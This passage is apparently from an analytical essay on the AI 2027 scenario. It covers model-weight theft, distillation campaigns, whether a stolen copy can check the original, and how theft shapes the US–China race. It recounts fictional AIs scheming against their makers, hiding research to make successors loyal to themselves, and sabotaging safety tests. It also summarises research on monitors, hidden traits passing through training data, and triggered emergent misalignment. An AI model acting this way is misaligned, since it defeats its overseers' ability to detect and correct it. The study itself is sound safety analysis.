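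DeepCent and OpenBrain are near parity for a few months at most. They are closest in April, two months after the theft. By August DeepCent has deployed Agent-2 and trained it further, but it is moving at only about half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. By December OpenBrain is moving five times as fast as DeepCent.

Some of the December gap comes from sabotage. Dean assumes that by then American cyberattacks are reducing DeepCent's multiplier by about 40%, while Chinese attacks are reducing OpenBrain's by 5%. Without sabotage, the multipliers would be roughly 1,050 for OpenBrain and 330 for DeepCent, a ratio of a little over 3, which is still far wider than before the theft.

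The last column is kinder to DeepCent. It falls from eight months to one and then stays around two, so on these figures the theft brings a lasting gain in calendar time. The ratio grows anyway, because OpenBrain's progress is accelerating so fast that being two months late means working at a fraction of its speed. (The story itself is a little harsher than Dean's table, since it has DeepCent slip to three months behind in November.)

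The ratio also understates the gap between the two companies in December 2026, because when AI adds little to anybody's research, every multiplier is near one, even if one company has a much better model. Each multiplier also compares a developer with its own speed without AI. If DeepCent's researchers would be slower than OpenBrain's without AI, because they have fewer chips, the real difference in speed is larger than the ratio at every date.

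The theft isn't the only reason for DeepCent's better position. China also merges its AI companies' research, and until August its last spy reports on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. AI 2027 doesn't separate these effects. Together they seem to put DeepCent ahead of most of OpenBrain's American competitors. In July 2027 those companies release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January, which suggests a lag of nearly six months, though they may have better models in-house.

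### What two months are worth

A follower two months behind lacks whatever the leader discovered in the last two months. With a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain discovers in that time what would ordinarily take 20 months, or 50 months with a multiplier of 25.

OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 in June 2027 to 25 in August, but the calculation above treats it as constant. If it grows at a steady percentage rate, it averages about 16, and DeepCent's two-month lag in August amounts to about 33 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. In mid-2026, when the multiplier was about 1.5, a six-month lag amounted to nine months. So DeepCent's lag has shrunk by two-thirds in calendar time, but the research it is missing has more than tripled.

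One can also express the gap as the extra compute needed to make up for it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate held, a developer nine months behind in algorithms could match the leader by using a little over twice as much compute. A developer 33 months behind would need about 17 times as much, whereas DeepCent has half as much compute as OpenBrain.

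Diminishing returns could let the follower catch up without stealing anything. AI 2027 gives the example of a field in which human researchers would run out of good ideas after five to ten years. AIs working a hundred times faster would run out after 18 to 37 days, and a rival two months behind would soon catch up. In the story, OpenBrain approaches the limits of Agent-4's design in the autumn, but Agent-4 finds a new design, and OpenBrain has Agent-5 by November. If OpenBrain had been stuck for half a year, the balance of power would look very different. It is hard to say in advance whether a leader is more likely to get stuck or to find a new design in time.

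### How much lag a defender can tolerate

Kokotajlo doubts that a defence could survive a six-month lag, because a stronger AI might think of a strategy that the defenders' AI had missed, or undermine their countermeasures. Davidson replies that physical construction takes years.

In AI 2027, a defender six months behind would have its own superintelligence by mid-2028, with two years left to install filters and sensors before the attack. This supports Davidson. But in the first six months of 2028, "a century has passed within the Agent-5 collective", which gives it a lot of time to look for a weapon that filters don't stop.

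Much depends on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The scenario has nine months between the first AI that can do all the work of a company's best coder, in March 2027, and superintelligence in December. Its authors think progress over the course of 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. Applied to those nine months, that range changes the meaning of a six-month lag completely:

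- At the scenario's own pace, the rival has something like June's Agent-3 when OpenBrain reaches superintelligence. Agent-3 is a superb coder, but the best human researchers can still improve on its work.
- At a fifth of that pace, the nine months become almost four years. A rival six months behind is then only about an eighth of the way behind, and its AI is probably not much weaker than the leader's.
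- At five times the pace, the whole stretch takes less than two months. The leader has superintelligence before the rival has even automated its coding, and DeepCent's two months would hardly be better.

Davidson's reply also depends on how fast the physical economy grows. If an economy of robot factories doubles in size every year, a six-month head start makes the leader's economy about 1.4 times as large as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the leader's economy is 64 times as large, and an attacker could build many drones before the defenders finished installing sensors.

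Hacking needs no factories, so the software gap has its full effect there. Dean measures an AI by its hacking horizon, the length of task on which it succeeds half the time, measured in the hours a team of five top professionals would need. In August 2027, OpenBrain's best AI has a horizon of 400 hours and DeepCent's has 100. By December, OpenBrain's has 200,000 hours, about a century of full-time work for the team, and DeepCent's has 4,000, about two years, so the ratio has grown from 4 to 50.

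In January 2025, Dean asked ten specialists how large an advantage the United States would need to gain an extra month's lead over China through three months of sabotage. They estimated about 23-fold. They were judging much less capable AIs, so their answer may not apply to December 2027. But if this estimate is roughly right, DeepCent could still protect itself fairly well in August but not by the end of the year. An American city that relied on DeepCent's AI for its defence would have the same problem, and air filters would not help if the attacker could switch them off.

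A lag of two or three months may therefore be short enough for physical defences, at least if a takeover takes years, but too long for computer security once the leader's progress has accelerated sharply. Defenders could reduce the security problem by building simple, well-checked systems early, while the two AIs are still close in capability. The stolen model gives them a few months to do that.

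### Stolen methods last longer than stolen models

A thief who worries about falling behind again might prefer to steal the leader's methods, the algorithmic secrets that Chinese spies keep collecting in AI 2027. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods insights, a term that covers anything from a new architecture to a trick for running a trained model more cheaply. Stolen weights give a thief capabilities he can use at once, without doing any research, but he can apply an insight to every model he trains from then on.

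Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Someone who stole this method before it was published would not have gained a model to run, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more useful.

The value of an insight depends on who steals it. Someone without the chips, data and engineers to follow a training recipe has no use for it, except perhaps to sell it to someone who has them. In AI 2027, Russia is in that position. China has engineers and data but is short of chips, so methods that save compute are especially attractive to it.

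The Chinese company DeepSeek's models show how much efficient methods can save, though people sometimes exaggerate the savings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that V3 and R1 competed with leading American models on several benchmarks with perhaps a tenth of the compute and budget. But the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported covered only V3's final training run, not the research and failed experiments before it. Analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

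Methods also leak more easily than weights. The twenty specialists in RAND's study rated human spying and careless employees as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, from amateurs up. Even the idea behind the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, is simple enough to leak in a phone call. At the highest of the study's five levels of protection, developers would have to ban remote work, restrict travel and house some researchers on site, which few would accept.

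The faster research moves, the sooner a stolen method loses its value. Suppose OpenBrain has a method that DeepCent's people would need a year to find without AI. With a multiplier of 10, DeepCent finds it in about five weeks, so stealing it saves five weeks instead of a year. OpenBrain, with a multiplier of 25, makes a year's worth of new discoveries roughly every two weeks, so the follower needs a steady supply of leaks to stay close. In the story, DeepCent loses its last spy in August, and by November it has slipped from two months behind to three. The compute deficit explains at least part of that, but losing the spy probably contributed.

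Weights and methods complement each other, because the stolen model can do the work of trying out new methods and the spies can report which ones to try. If China could have only one of them in early 2027, the weights would probably help more over the next few months, and access to OpenBrain's methods would probably help more over a longer period. For a defence that needs years, access to the methods looks more valuable, provided that it lasts.

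### Copying a model by questioning it

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can be done without a break-in or a spy. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

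The reported numbers then grew. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported that Anthropic had alleged to American senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory ran nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. By September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Those periods overlap, so either the traffic rose sharply after the first count or Anthropic had at first found only a small part of it. Anthropic also counted more than 23 million exchanges by Moonshot from May to July, and over 12 million by DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported at the end of September that OpenAI had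 also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, goes further than the companies. The agencies trace the six firms' campaigns back to at least late 2024, and allege that the Chinese government probably knew of them and that distillation is the core of how the firms develop AI. They date Alibaba's and MiniMax's copying of programming skills to late 2025, and say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its model Kimi K3. They allege that the firms get round bans on Chinese users by going through a grey market of intermediaries, and switch routes automatically when an American company blocks one.

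China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and threatened to retaliate if the United States took measures against Chinese AI companies. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and that Washington is applying a double standard. The ministry is right about the technique, which Anthropic itself calls legitimate and widespread, since developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to the fake accounts and to copying without permission.

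How much distillation closes the gap is much less clear than how often it happens. The agencies say it significantly shortens development but don't say by how many months. They infer its central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is suggestive but doesn't show how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all had models in the top 15 of a leading performance ranking in February 2026, according to TechInformed, and their own research and engineering presumably contributed a good deal to that.

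Someone who wants many actors to hold strong AI has reason to prefer distillation to theft. Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, whereas the theft in AI 2027 benefits one, and distillation requires no intelligence service. But the American companies can make distillation harder. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. At the upper end, a campaign would need a hundred times as many exchanges to collect the same amount. The distillers will adapt, as they have before, so the reduction may not last.

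A more basic limit is that distillation requires access to the model. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself from January 2027 and releases nothing better than Agent-1 until July, when it releases a smaller version of Agent-3. For that half year, a distiller could learn only from an outdated model, while OpenBrain's research sped up from about three times the normal pace to more than ten times. China gets Agent-2 in February by stealing the weights. Holding back the best models therefore reduces what a rival can gain from distillation and increases what it can gain from theft.

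## Whether a stolen model can serve as a check on the original

A stolen model can't protect people from the original if it turns on them for the same reasons. China's AI in the scenario begins as a copy of OpenBrain's Agent-2, so it could inherit that model's flaws. AI 2027 guesses that Agent-2 is "mostly aligned", though it tends to flatter people and repeat OpenBrain's party line. Agent-3 is misaligned but doesn't plot against anyone. Only Agent-4 schemes against its makers, and China never gets a copy of it. These guesses seem tentative, since AI 2027 elsewhere calls Agent-4 misaligned "like all its predecessors", which would include Agent-2.

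DeepCent's later models become misaligned anyway. By July 2028 in the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 secretly admits to its American counterpart that it cares nothing for China and would happily betray the population. So the theft in this story gives a second developer the same base to build on rather than a scheming AI, and under the same pressure that developer ends up with the same kind of problem.

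### How DeepCent repeats OpenBrain's mistake

In the scenario, a model that has only learned to predict text is harmless. Training it to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant also works. The damage comes later, when developers reward the model for completing long and difficult tasks. They can check whether a program runs, but outside a few areas they can't tell an honest report from one that only looks honest. The model therefore learns a looser idea of honesty that interferes less with its tasks. Habits that help with many tasks, such as gathering resources or impressing people, gradually become goals in their own right.

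Any developer that trains for results faster than it learns to check them could have this problem, but DeepCent is less able to avoid it than OpenBrain. In January 2028 of the slowdown ending, DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects its own model of the same fault, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. It has even less alignment expertise than OpenBrain had the previous August, when OpenBrain's inner circle had only about ten people with a year or more of experience in aligning superhuman AI. Hundreds of experts offer quick solutions, and DeepCent picks one that looks good to everyone in the room.

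OpenBrain's recovery in the same ending suggests that the stolen base model isn't why China's AI is misaligned. AI 2027 explains in a note that researchers build Safer-1 on the pretraining of Agent-2, the model China stole. Safer-1 is misaligned too, because its training environment is largely the same as before. But the researchers can read its reasoning, so they try many training methods, compare each result with what they wanted, and arrive at Safer-2, which has a similar architecture and is aligned. If AI 2027 is right about the causes, China could have built a trustworthy AI from what it stole, given more time, more experts and a willingness to fall behind.

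Gatlen, who wrote a long reply to the scenario, thinks a theft of Agent-4 is more likely than the story suggests. He argues that open models are perhaps a year behind the best private ones, so China has little reason to use up its spies on an early theft and might save them for Agent-4 or Agent-5. If China stole Agent-4, it would have an AI that already hides its goals and is good at passing tests. China could retrain it, but when OpenBrain does a bit of retraining in the race ending and changes the rules Agent-4 is supposed to follow, the warning signs go away and Agent-4 carries on more cautiously.

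### Two chances or one

A second AI is most useful when its alignment doesn't depend on the first one's. Suppose, for illustration, that every AI has a 30% chance of turning out aligned. The table gives the chance that at least one of several AIs is aligned. In the middle column, a single outcome applies to all the AIs half the time, and otherwise their outcomes are independent.

| Number of AIs | Independent | Same fate half the time | Always the same fate |
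|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | about 40% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 57% | 30% |
| Very many | almost 100% | 65% | 30% |

The 51% is one minus the chance that both fail (1 − 0.7²). With five, it is 1 − 0.7⁵. The last column, where a second copy adds nothing, describes a thief who runs the stolen file unchanged. If he trains it further in his own way, his case shifts to the left, but nobody knows how far. In the middle column, the chance never rises above 65% however many developers are added, so making two AIs more independent can help more than adding several that resemble each other.

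Even the 51% chance that at least one AI is aligned overstates the benefit of having two, because people also have to know which AI to believe. With two independent AIs, there is a 9% chance that both are aligned and a 42% chance that exactly one is. In the second case, people may face two very capable systems accusing each other of treachery.

### What the thief gets with the file and what he doesn't

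The thief gets everything that training put into the weights, including things OpenBrain doesn't know about. A stolen copy of Agent-2 would also be sycophantic, and it would have any hidden disposition that OpenBrain's tests missed. Someone could also have planted a behaviour on purpose. The slowdown ending describes how a few executives and security staff might secretly train the company's models to be loyal to them, while the models still claimed to obey everyone else. A developer that expected a theft could plant a weakness in the same way.

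Most of OpenBrain's safeguards are separate from the weights. By April 2027 it uses weaker AIs to monitor Agent-3, sets up fake opportunities for it to misbehave, and uses probes, which are small detectors trained to recognise bad intentions from a model's internal activity. A thief can build similar safeguards, but without OpenBrain's test records or the people who know what the results meant. OpenBrain sometimes patches bad behaviour without knowing whether it has fixed the cause. Its staff at least remember what they patched, while DeepCent can't tell which parts of the model's good behaviour are recent patches.

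OpenBrain still has Agent-2 and uses it to monitor later models. By November 2027, Agent-2 does most of the monitoring of Agent-5, although it is hopelessly outclassed. If Agent-2 could expose Agent-4 or Agent-5, OpenBrain's own copies could do so too. The theft gives another party control of the same model but doesn't add a new kind of monitor.

### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. Across 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, most with ten possible answers, pairs agreed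 42% of the time when both were wrong, against roughly 13% by chance.

Models with a common origin overlapped more. In the larger set, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with about 8. The closest analogue to a stolen model is probably a pair from Meta, made up of a text-only model and an image-handling model built on a relative of it. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. DeepCent's version of Agent-2 would be similarly related to OpenBrain's, at least until training had changed it a great deal.

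However, models developed separately can still make similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that the errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even after controlling for developer and architecture. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that corrects for accuracy and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. These findings support Abram Demski's point, in a comment on Kokotajlo's post, that even many companies would train on similar data with similar methods. He added that contaminated data can already make one AI act like another. DeepCent might therefore have reproduced many of OpenBrain's errors without stealing anything.

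Both studies also looked at one model grading another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a judge gives too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. This effect is larger for models from its own family. The judge also underrates models more accurate than itself, because it can't recognise correct answers it couldn't have produced. When judging Agent-4, Agent-2 would miss errors that the two share and raise false alarms about work it didn't understand. OpenBrain would soon learn to ignore those alarms.

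These experiments concern facts and ratings of job applicants, though, and a shared mistake about chemistry doesn't imply a shared wish to deceive people. Some of the agreement may also come from unusually tempting wrong answers, or from errors in the answer key, which would cause good models to be marked wrong on the same questions. The results are good evidence that two related AIs would overlook the same flaw in a piece of code or a safety argument, but much weaker evidence that they would have the same goals.

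### Traits that pass through innocent-looking data

DeepCent will use the stolen model to write training data and help build its successors, so a hidden trait might outlast Agent-2. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported one way this can happen, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They throw out any answer that contains anything except numbers, and train a second model, the student, on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal, even though there were no animals in its training data.

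Cloud and colleagues traced the effect to shared starting weights. If teacher and student have these in common, then under certain conditions, training the student on almost anything the teacher produces also makes it more like the teacher in other respects. They found no such transfer between models that started from different weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that a common start is necessary, because without it the student's network would not connect the same odd patterns of numbers with the same preference as the teacher's does.

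Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much a common base matters by varying one thing at a time in small models. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a comparison group taught by an unbiased teacher. Among those students, the median gain was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, the share fell to 19% and the median gain to 0.8 points. So a common base isn't strictly necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger.

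That result applies to students that see only the teacher's text, as when a company distils a model over the internet. Someone who holds the weights can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next word. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), which studies misaligned behaviour instead of favourite animals, calls this a richer channel for transfer. When Tang and colleagues trained students on such probabilities, related pairs no longer had a consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs they tried. This was partly because the probabilities include those of the animal names themselves, and transfer dropped sharply when the researchers removed them. It would be harder to filter out a disposition to deceive in this way, because nobody has a list of the words that carry it.

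The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a model on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher while showing it a standard opening instruction. The trained model named wolves in up to 50% of its answers with the same instruction, but in only 13% without any instruction, close to the 9% it started with. The effect vanished when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which adds a small set of adjustable numbers to a frozen model. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of their small model, so the results may differ because of the models and settings.

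If DeepCent continues to train Agent-2 on data that Agent-2 has written, those are the conditions under which the effect is strongest, and filtering the data for suspicious content may not help. If it trains a new model from scratch and uses Agent-2 only to write some of the text, much less is likely to pass to the new model. But most of these experiments tested harmless preferences, and most of Tang and colleagues' detailed results come from models with 160 million parameters, whereas Agent-3 in the scenario has trillions. These results are far from showing that a complicated set of goals survives several generations of training.

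### What the thief's own training changes

A thief who distrusts the stolen model will try to train the bad behaviour out of it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on whether that works. The researchers used an effect called emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. For example, a model trained on code with hidden security holes may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 this training and then tried to repair them with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation.

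The repaired models could look fine on the standard test questions. But when the researchers made the questions resemble the old training data, for instance by asking for the answer as Python code, the bad behaviour came back. In a related experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were good conversation. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the ordinary questions, but 22% of the time when the prompt asked for code formatting. For GPT-4.1, the rate with code formatting was 31%.

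OpenBrain has at least some idea of what its models learned from, and can look for prompts that resemble the worst of that material. DeepCent would have to guess, unless its spies had also stolen the training data. It could easily conclude that a model was safe after tests that never included the trigger. Still, the repairs in these experiments often removed the misbehaviour in ordinary situations and made it rarer even when the trigger was present. The researchers had also created the fault deliberately, with training far cruder than whatever produced Agent-2's flaws.

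Further training can also change a model in ways nobody intended. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on even neutral data made models' preferences drift, some up and some down, and that the initially strongest preferences shifted most. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers made models misbehave and then trained them on labels meant to make their answers more consistent. The best methods reduced cheating on tasks in 80% of runs and emergent misalignment in about 75%. But every method made sycophancy worse more often than better, reducing it in only 12 to 42% of runs. Sycophancy is the one flaw the scenario attributes to Agent-2.

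DeepCent could also introduce faults that OpenBrain's models never had. A government that trained its stolen model to break into American computers would be repeating something close to the insecure-code experiment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that emergent misalignment appears late, after a model has nearly finished learning its task. Stopping early eliminated it and kept an average of 93% of the performance. A careful developer would probably accept that loss, but DeepCent, which is two months behind and has half of OpenBrain's chips, might train for longer to get the remaining 7%.

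Different training makes the two AIs less alike, which raises the chance in the illustration's table that at least one is aligned. But it can also lower the chance that the second AI is aligned. Suppose DeepCent's haste cuts that chance from 30% to 10%. Even if the two AIs are then independent, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37%. That is less than the 40% for two equally careful developers whose AIs share a fate half the time.

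### Whether anyone would trust it

DeepCent might still succeed and offer the United States an AI to check what Agent-5 was telling the government. Kokotajlo objects that American leaders would not and should not trust a Chinese analyser. This objection would hold even if the AI were perfectly aligned with its makers, because they work for a rival government that has just stolen from OpenBrain. China might have trained the AI to be honest about everything except what mattered most to China.

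DeepCent's model descends from an American one, but that would help only a little. OpenBrain knows Agent-2 well and still has the original, so with a copy of DeepCent's version it could see which weights had changed. But China would have to hand over its best model to an enemy, and OpenBrain would still have to work out what the changes did.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the Americans offer to check China's DeepCent-2, which Safer-4 strongly suspects is faking its good behaviour. American diplomats say they can prove it if China gives them access to the weights, but China's leaders suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then offer tests that the Chinese can run in their own datacentres. The Chinese have older models build and run them, and the results indicate that DeepCent-2 is aligned. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2, which has effectively been in charge of security there,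 may have sabotaged the tests, and talks on the subject make no progress. Lie detectors for the human negotiators wouldn't resolve the dispute either, because China wouldn't trust American ones and DeepCent-2 could tamper with any that Chinese AIs had built.

So one side has a trustworthy AI that correctly identifies the danger, and the other side still can't use the warning. Lukas Finnveden argued under Kokotajlo's post that once AIs are capable enough, people would probably be unable to judge arguments about which ones were misaligned. An AI may know things that nobody can check, or make an argument so complicated that nobody can find the flaw in it. Tom Davidson was more hopeful because he could imagine evidence that people would understand, such as an AI trying to copy its own weights to another computer, or an experiment showing that it knew the right answer and withheld it. He conceded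 that a careful AI might avoid plans that would leave such evidence.

### What a second team might find

Davidson's kind of evidence points to the best argument for a stolen model as a check, which is that its value may come from the people who examine it. A second team with the full weights can inspect the model's internals, retrain it to bring out hidden behaviour, and question many copies separately, while customers can only exchange messages with it. The team also has no reason to protect OpenBrain's reputation, and may notice something that OpenBrain's own staff missed or their managers preferred not to hear.

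The slowdown ending shows how much such a team could achieve. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, which quintuples its alignment expertise and reduces groupthink. They isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each the same questions about its earlier research. The copies all tell the simplest lie, that the work is too complicated for humans to follow, but they can't coordinate the details, and their answers to follow-up questions contradict each other. A new lie detector helps the researchers work out that Agent-4 had been hiding its discoveries about how AI minds work so that it could use them to make its successor loyal to itself. That evidence is finally enough to get Agent-4 shut down. A Chinese team with a stolen Agent-4 could in principle have done the same.

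A copy can't give an independent second opinion on the original, but researchers can study it, and because the two models are identical, what they learn should apply to both. If Chinese researchers found a prompt that made Agent-4 reveal its plans, OpenBrain could try the same prompt on its own Agent-4 without having to trust DeepCent's AI or China's motives. Countries can share a method of evaluation like this more easily than they can build trust. Eli Lifland suggested in a comment on Kokotajlo's post that whether people can learn to evaluate alignment in 2028 matters more than whether they can build an aligned AI of human ability by then.

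This argument requires the theft of the dangerous model, but in the scenario China steals Agent-2, in which there may be little to find. Tests on Agent-2 could reveal weaknesses in OpenBrain's methods, but not what Agent-4 is planning. A stolen Agent-4 would also try to deceive its new owners. It took several dozen experts to catch Agent-4, and China has fewer. Gatlen raises a similar problem about the two countries' AIs, asking how the weaker one could verify that the stronger one wasn't deceiving it. Finally, China might prefer to keep a flaw secret and exploit it, because a weakness in the AI that runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity would be very useful to an intelligence service.

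In the race ending, China's researchers correctly conclude that the AI is misaligned without having a copy of Agent-4. The case they present in November 2027 frightens the General Secretary, and he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning, and the President agrees. By then OpenBrain is already using Agent-5. A month earlier, a test that OpenBrain's worried researchers could repeat on their own Agent-4 would have had a better chance of stopping OpenBrain, because the committee voted only six to four to keep using Agent-4, and two changed votes would have reversed the result.

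## How a theft changes the race between the United States and China

When OpenBrain's committee decides whether to stop using Agent-4, the main argument against stopping is that DeepCent is only two months behind. DeepCent got that close partly by building on the model China stole. So the theft may have prevented a pause that could have saved people, which would be a large loss to weigh against any benefit of having a second AI. Whether it prevented one depends on what OpenBrain and the American government would have done with a longer lead.

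### From a stolen file to a standoff over Taiwan

In AI 2027, the President orders cyberattacks on China after the theft, but they do no serious damage at first. China already has 40% of its AI compute in the Centralized Development Zone, a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, and has already cut the site off from outside networks. The threat of further attacks gives China a reason to keep concentrating compute there, and by August the zone holds more than half of the country's total. China also leaves chips at poorly protected sites out of the joint project for fear of American hackers.

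Both countries also move forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. The island matters to the AI race because the Taiwanese company TSMC supplies more than 80% of America's AI chips. By August, six months after the theft, hawks in Beijing are urging action against Taiwan. That month, the White House asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese datacentres as a last resort.

The theft explains only part of this. Chinese officials were already discussing a blockade or invasion of Taiwan in mid-2026. In Washington, AI rose from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities when officials saw how well Agent-2 could hack, before they knew that China had it. The grim mood in August came mostly from the discovery that AIs were doing most of the AI research. The theft directly caused the first cyberattacks and troop movements, and it probably made each government quicker to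 see the other's later moves as hostile.

Tighter security also weakens the people who might have slowed OpenBrain down. By May, the company's defence contract requires a security clearance for anyone who works on its models. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect political views, and some AI safety sympathisers who it fears might become whistleblowers. Four months later, the remaining members of the safety team have to persuade the company to stop using its best model. Some of this might have happened without the theft, because the President had decided on stricter security before anyone noticed it, but a spy scandal makes such dismissals much easier to justify.

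### Two months behind

In September, the safety team proposes to suspend Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor, even if it is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and they fear that pausing alone could give China the lead and, with it, control over the future.

The dispute reaches the new oversight committee in October, after a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Opponents of a pause repeat that DeepCent is just two months behind. They say a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and that both options seem extreme and unlikely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests, as a compromise, giving Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring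 while work continues at almost full speed. In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to carry on.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the aligned Safer-2 arrives in January 2028 and roughly matches Agent-4 as it was the previous October, which suggests that a pause would have set OpenBrain back about three months. DeepCent has caught up by December, since the theft took away most of OpenBrain's lead. Had DeepCent started six months behind, OpenBrain could have made the same repairs and probably stayed ahead. It might have had even more time than that, because DeepCent's own research would have been slower without Agent-2.

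But a two-month lead doesn't rule out a pause. The lead is the same in both endings. In the slowdown ending, the committee hears the same warning about DeepCent but votes six to four to slow down, because of public pressure and its members' fears of misalignment.

The race ending also suggests that a longer lead might not have been enough to make OpenBrain stop, because people who want to continue can probably find a reason however large their lead is. In October, OpenBrain's leaders keep going because China is too close. By November, China has fallen back and offers to pause as well. OpenBrain could then stop without being overtaken, if China kept its word, but its leaders refuse because they are winning.

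OpenBrain also has American competitors, which AI 2027 puts three to nine months behind it in late 2025. If China had stayed six months behind, OpenBrain's nearest rival might have been an American company three months behind. In the AI Futures Project scenario where two American rivals are only one month behind, OpenBrain would have little time to pause even if DeepCent did not exist.

But a government can deal with its own companies more easily than with foreign ones. In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct industry for national defence, to shut down the five leading competitors' projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The competitors' leaders agree in return for a place in the merged project. The President has no such power over DeepCent. An American rival one month behind may put more pressure on OpenBrain than a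 Chinese rival two months behind, but the Chinese rival gives Washington a better excuse to keep racing.

The theft seems to make a pause harder but not to cause the race. OpenBrain would have been competing with somebody anyway, and its leaders were inclined to continue. Still, four of the ten committee members wanted to stop despite the short lead, so a lead four months longer might have changed the result of the vote.

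### A formal model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out mathematically how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has these parts:

- Capability, *c*, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
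- Safety, *s*, is how many precautions a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of them).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing to another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

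In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, let Δ be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. The follower's AI would then work with a probability of just under *s* − Δ, which is also the follower's payoff. If the follower stays behind, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can choose a safety level up to Δ/*e*, but if it goes higher, the follower will take fewer precautions and win.

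To apply this to OpenBrain and DeepCent, suppose for illustration that dropping every precaution would speed a team up by twelve months. A six-month lead is then Δ = 0.5, and a two-month lead is about 0.17. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster for each lead.

| | Six-month lead | Two-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 67% |
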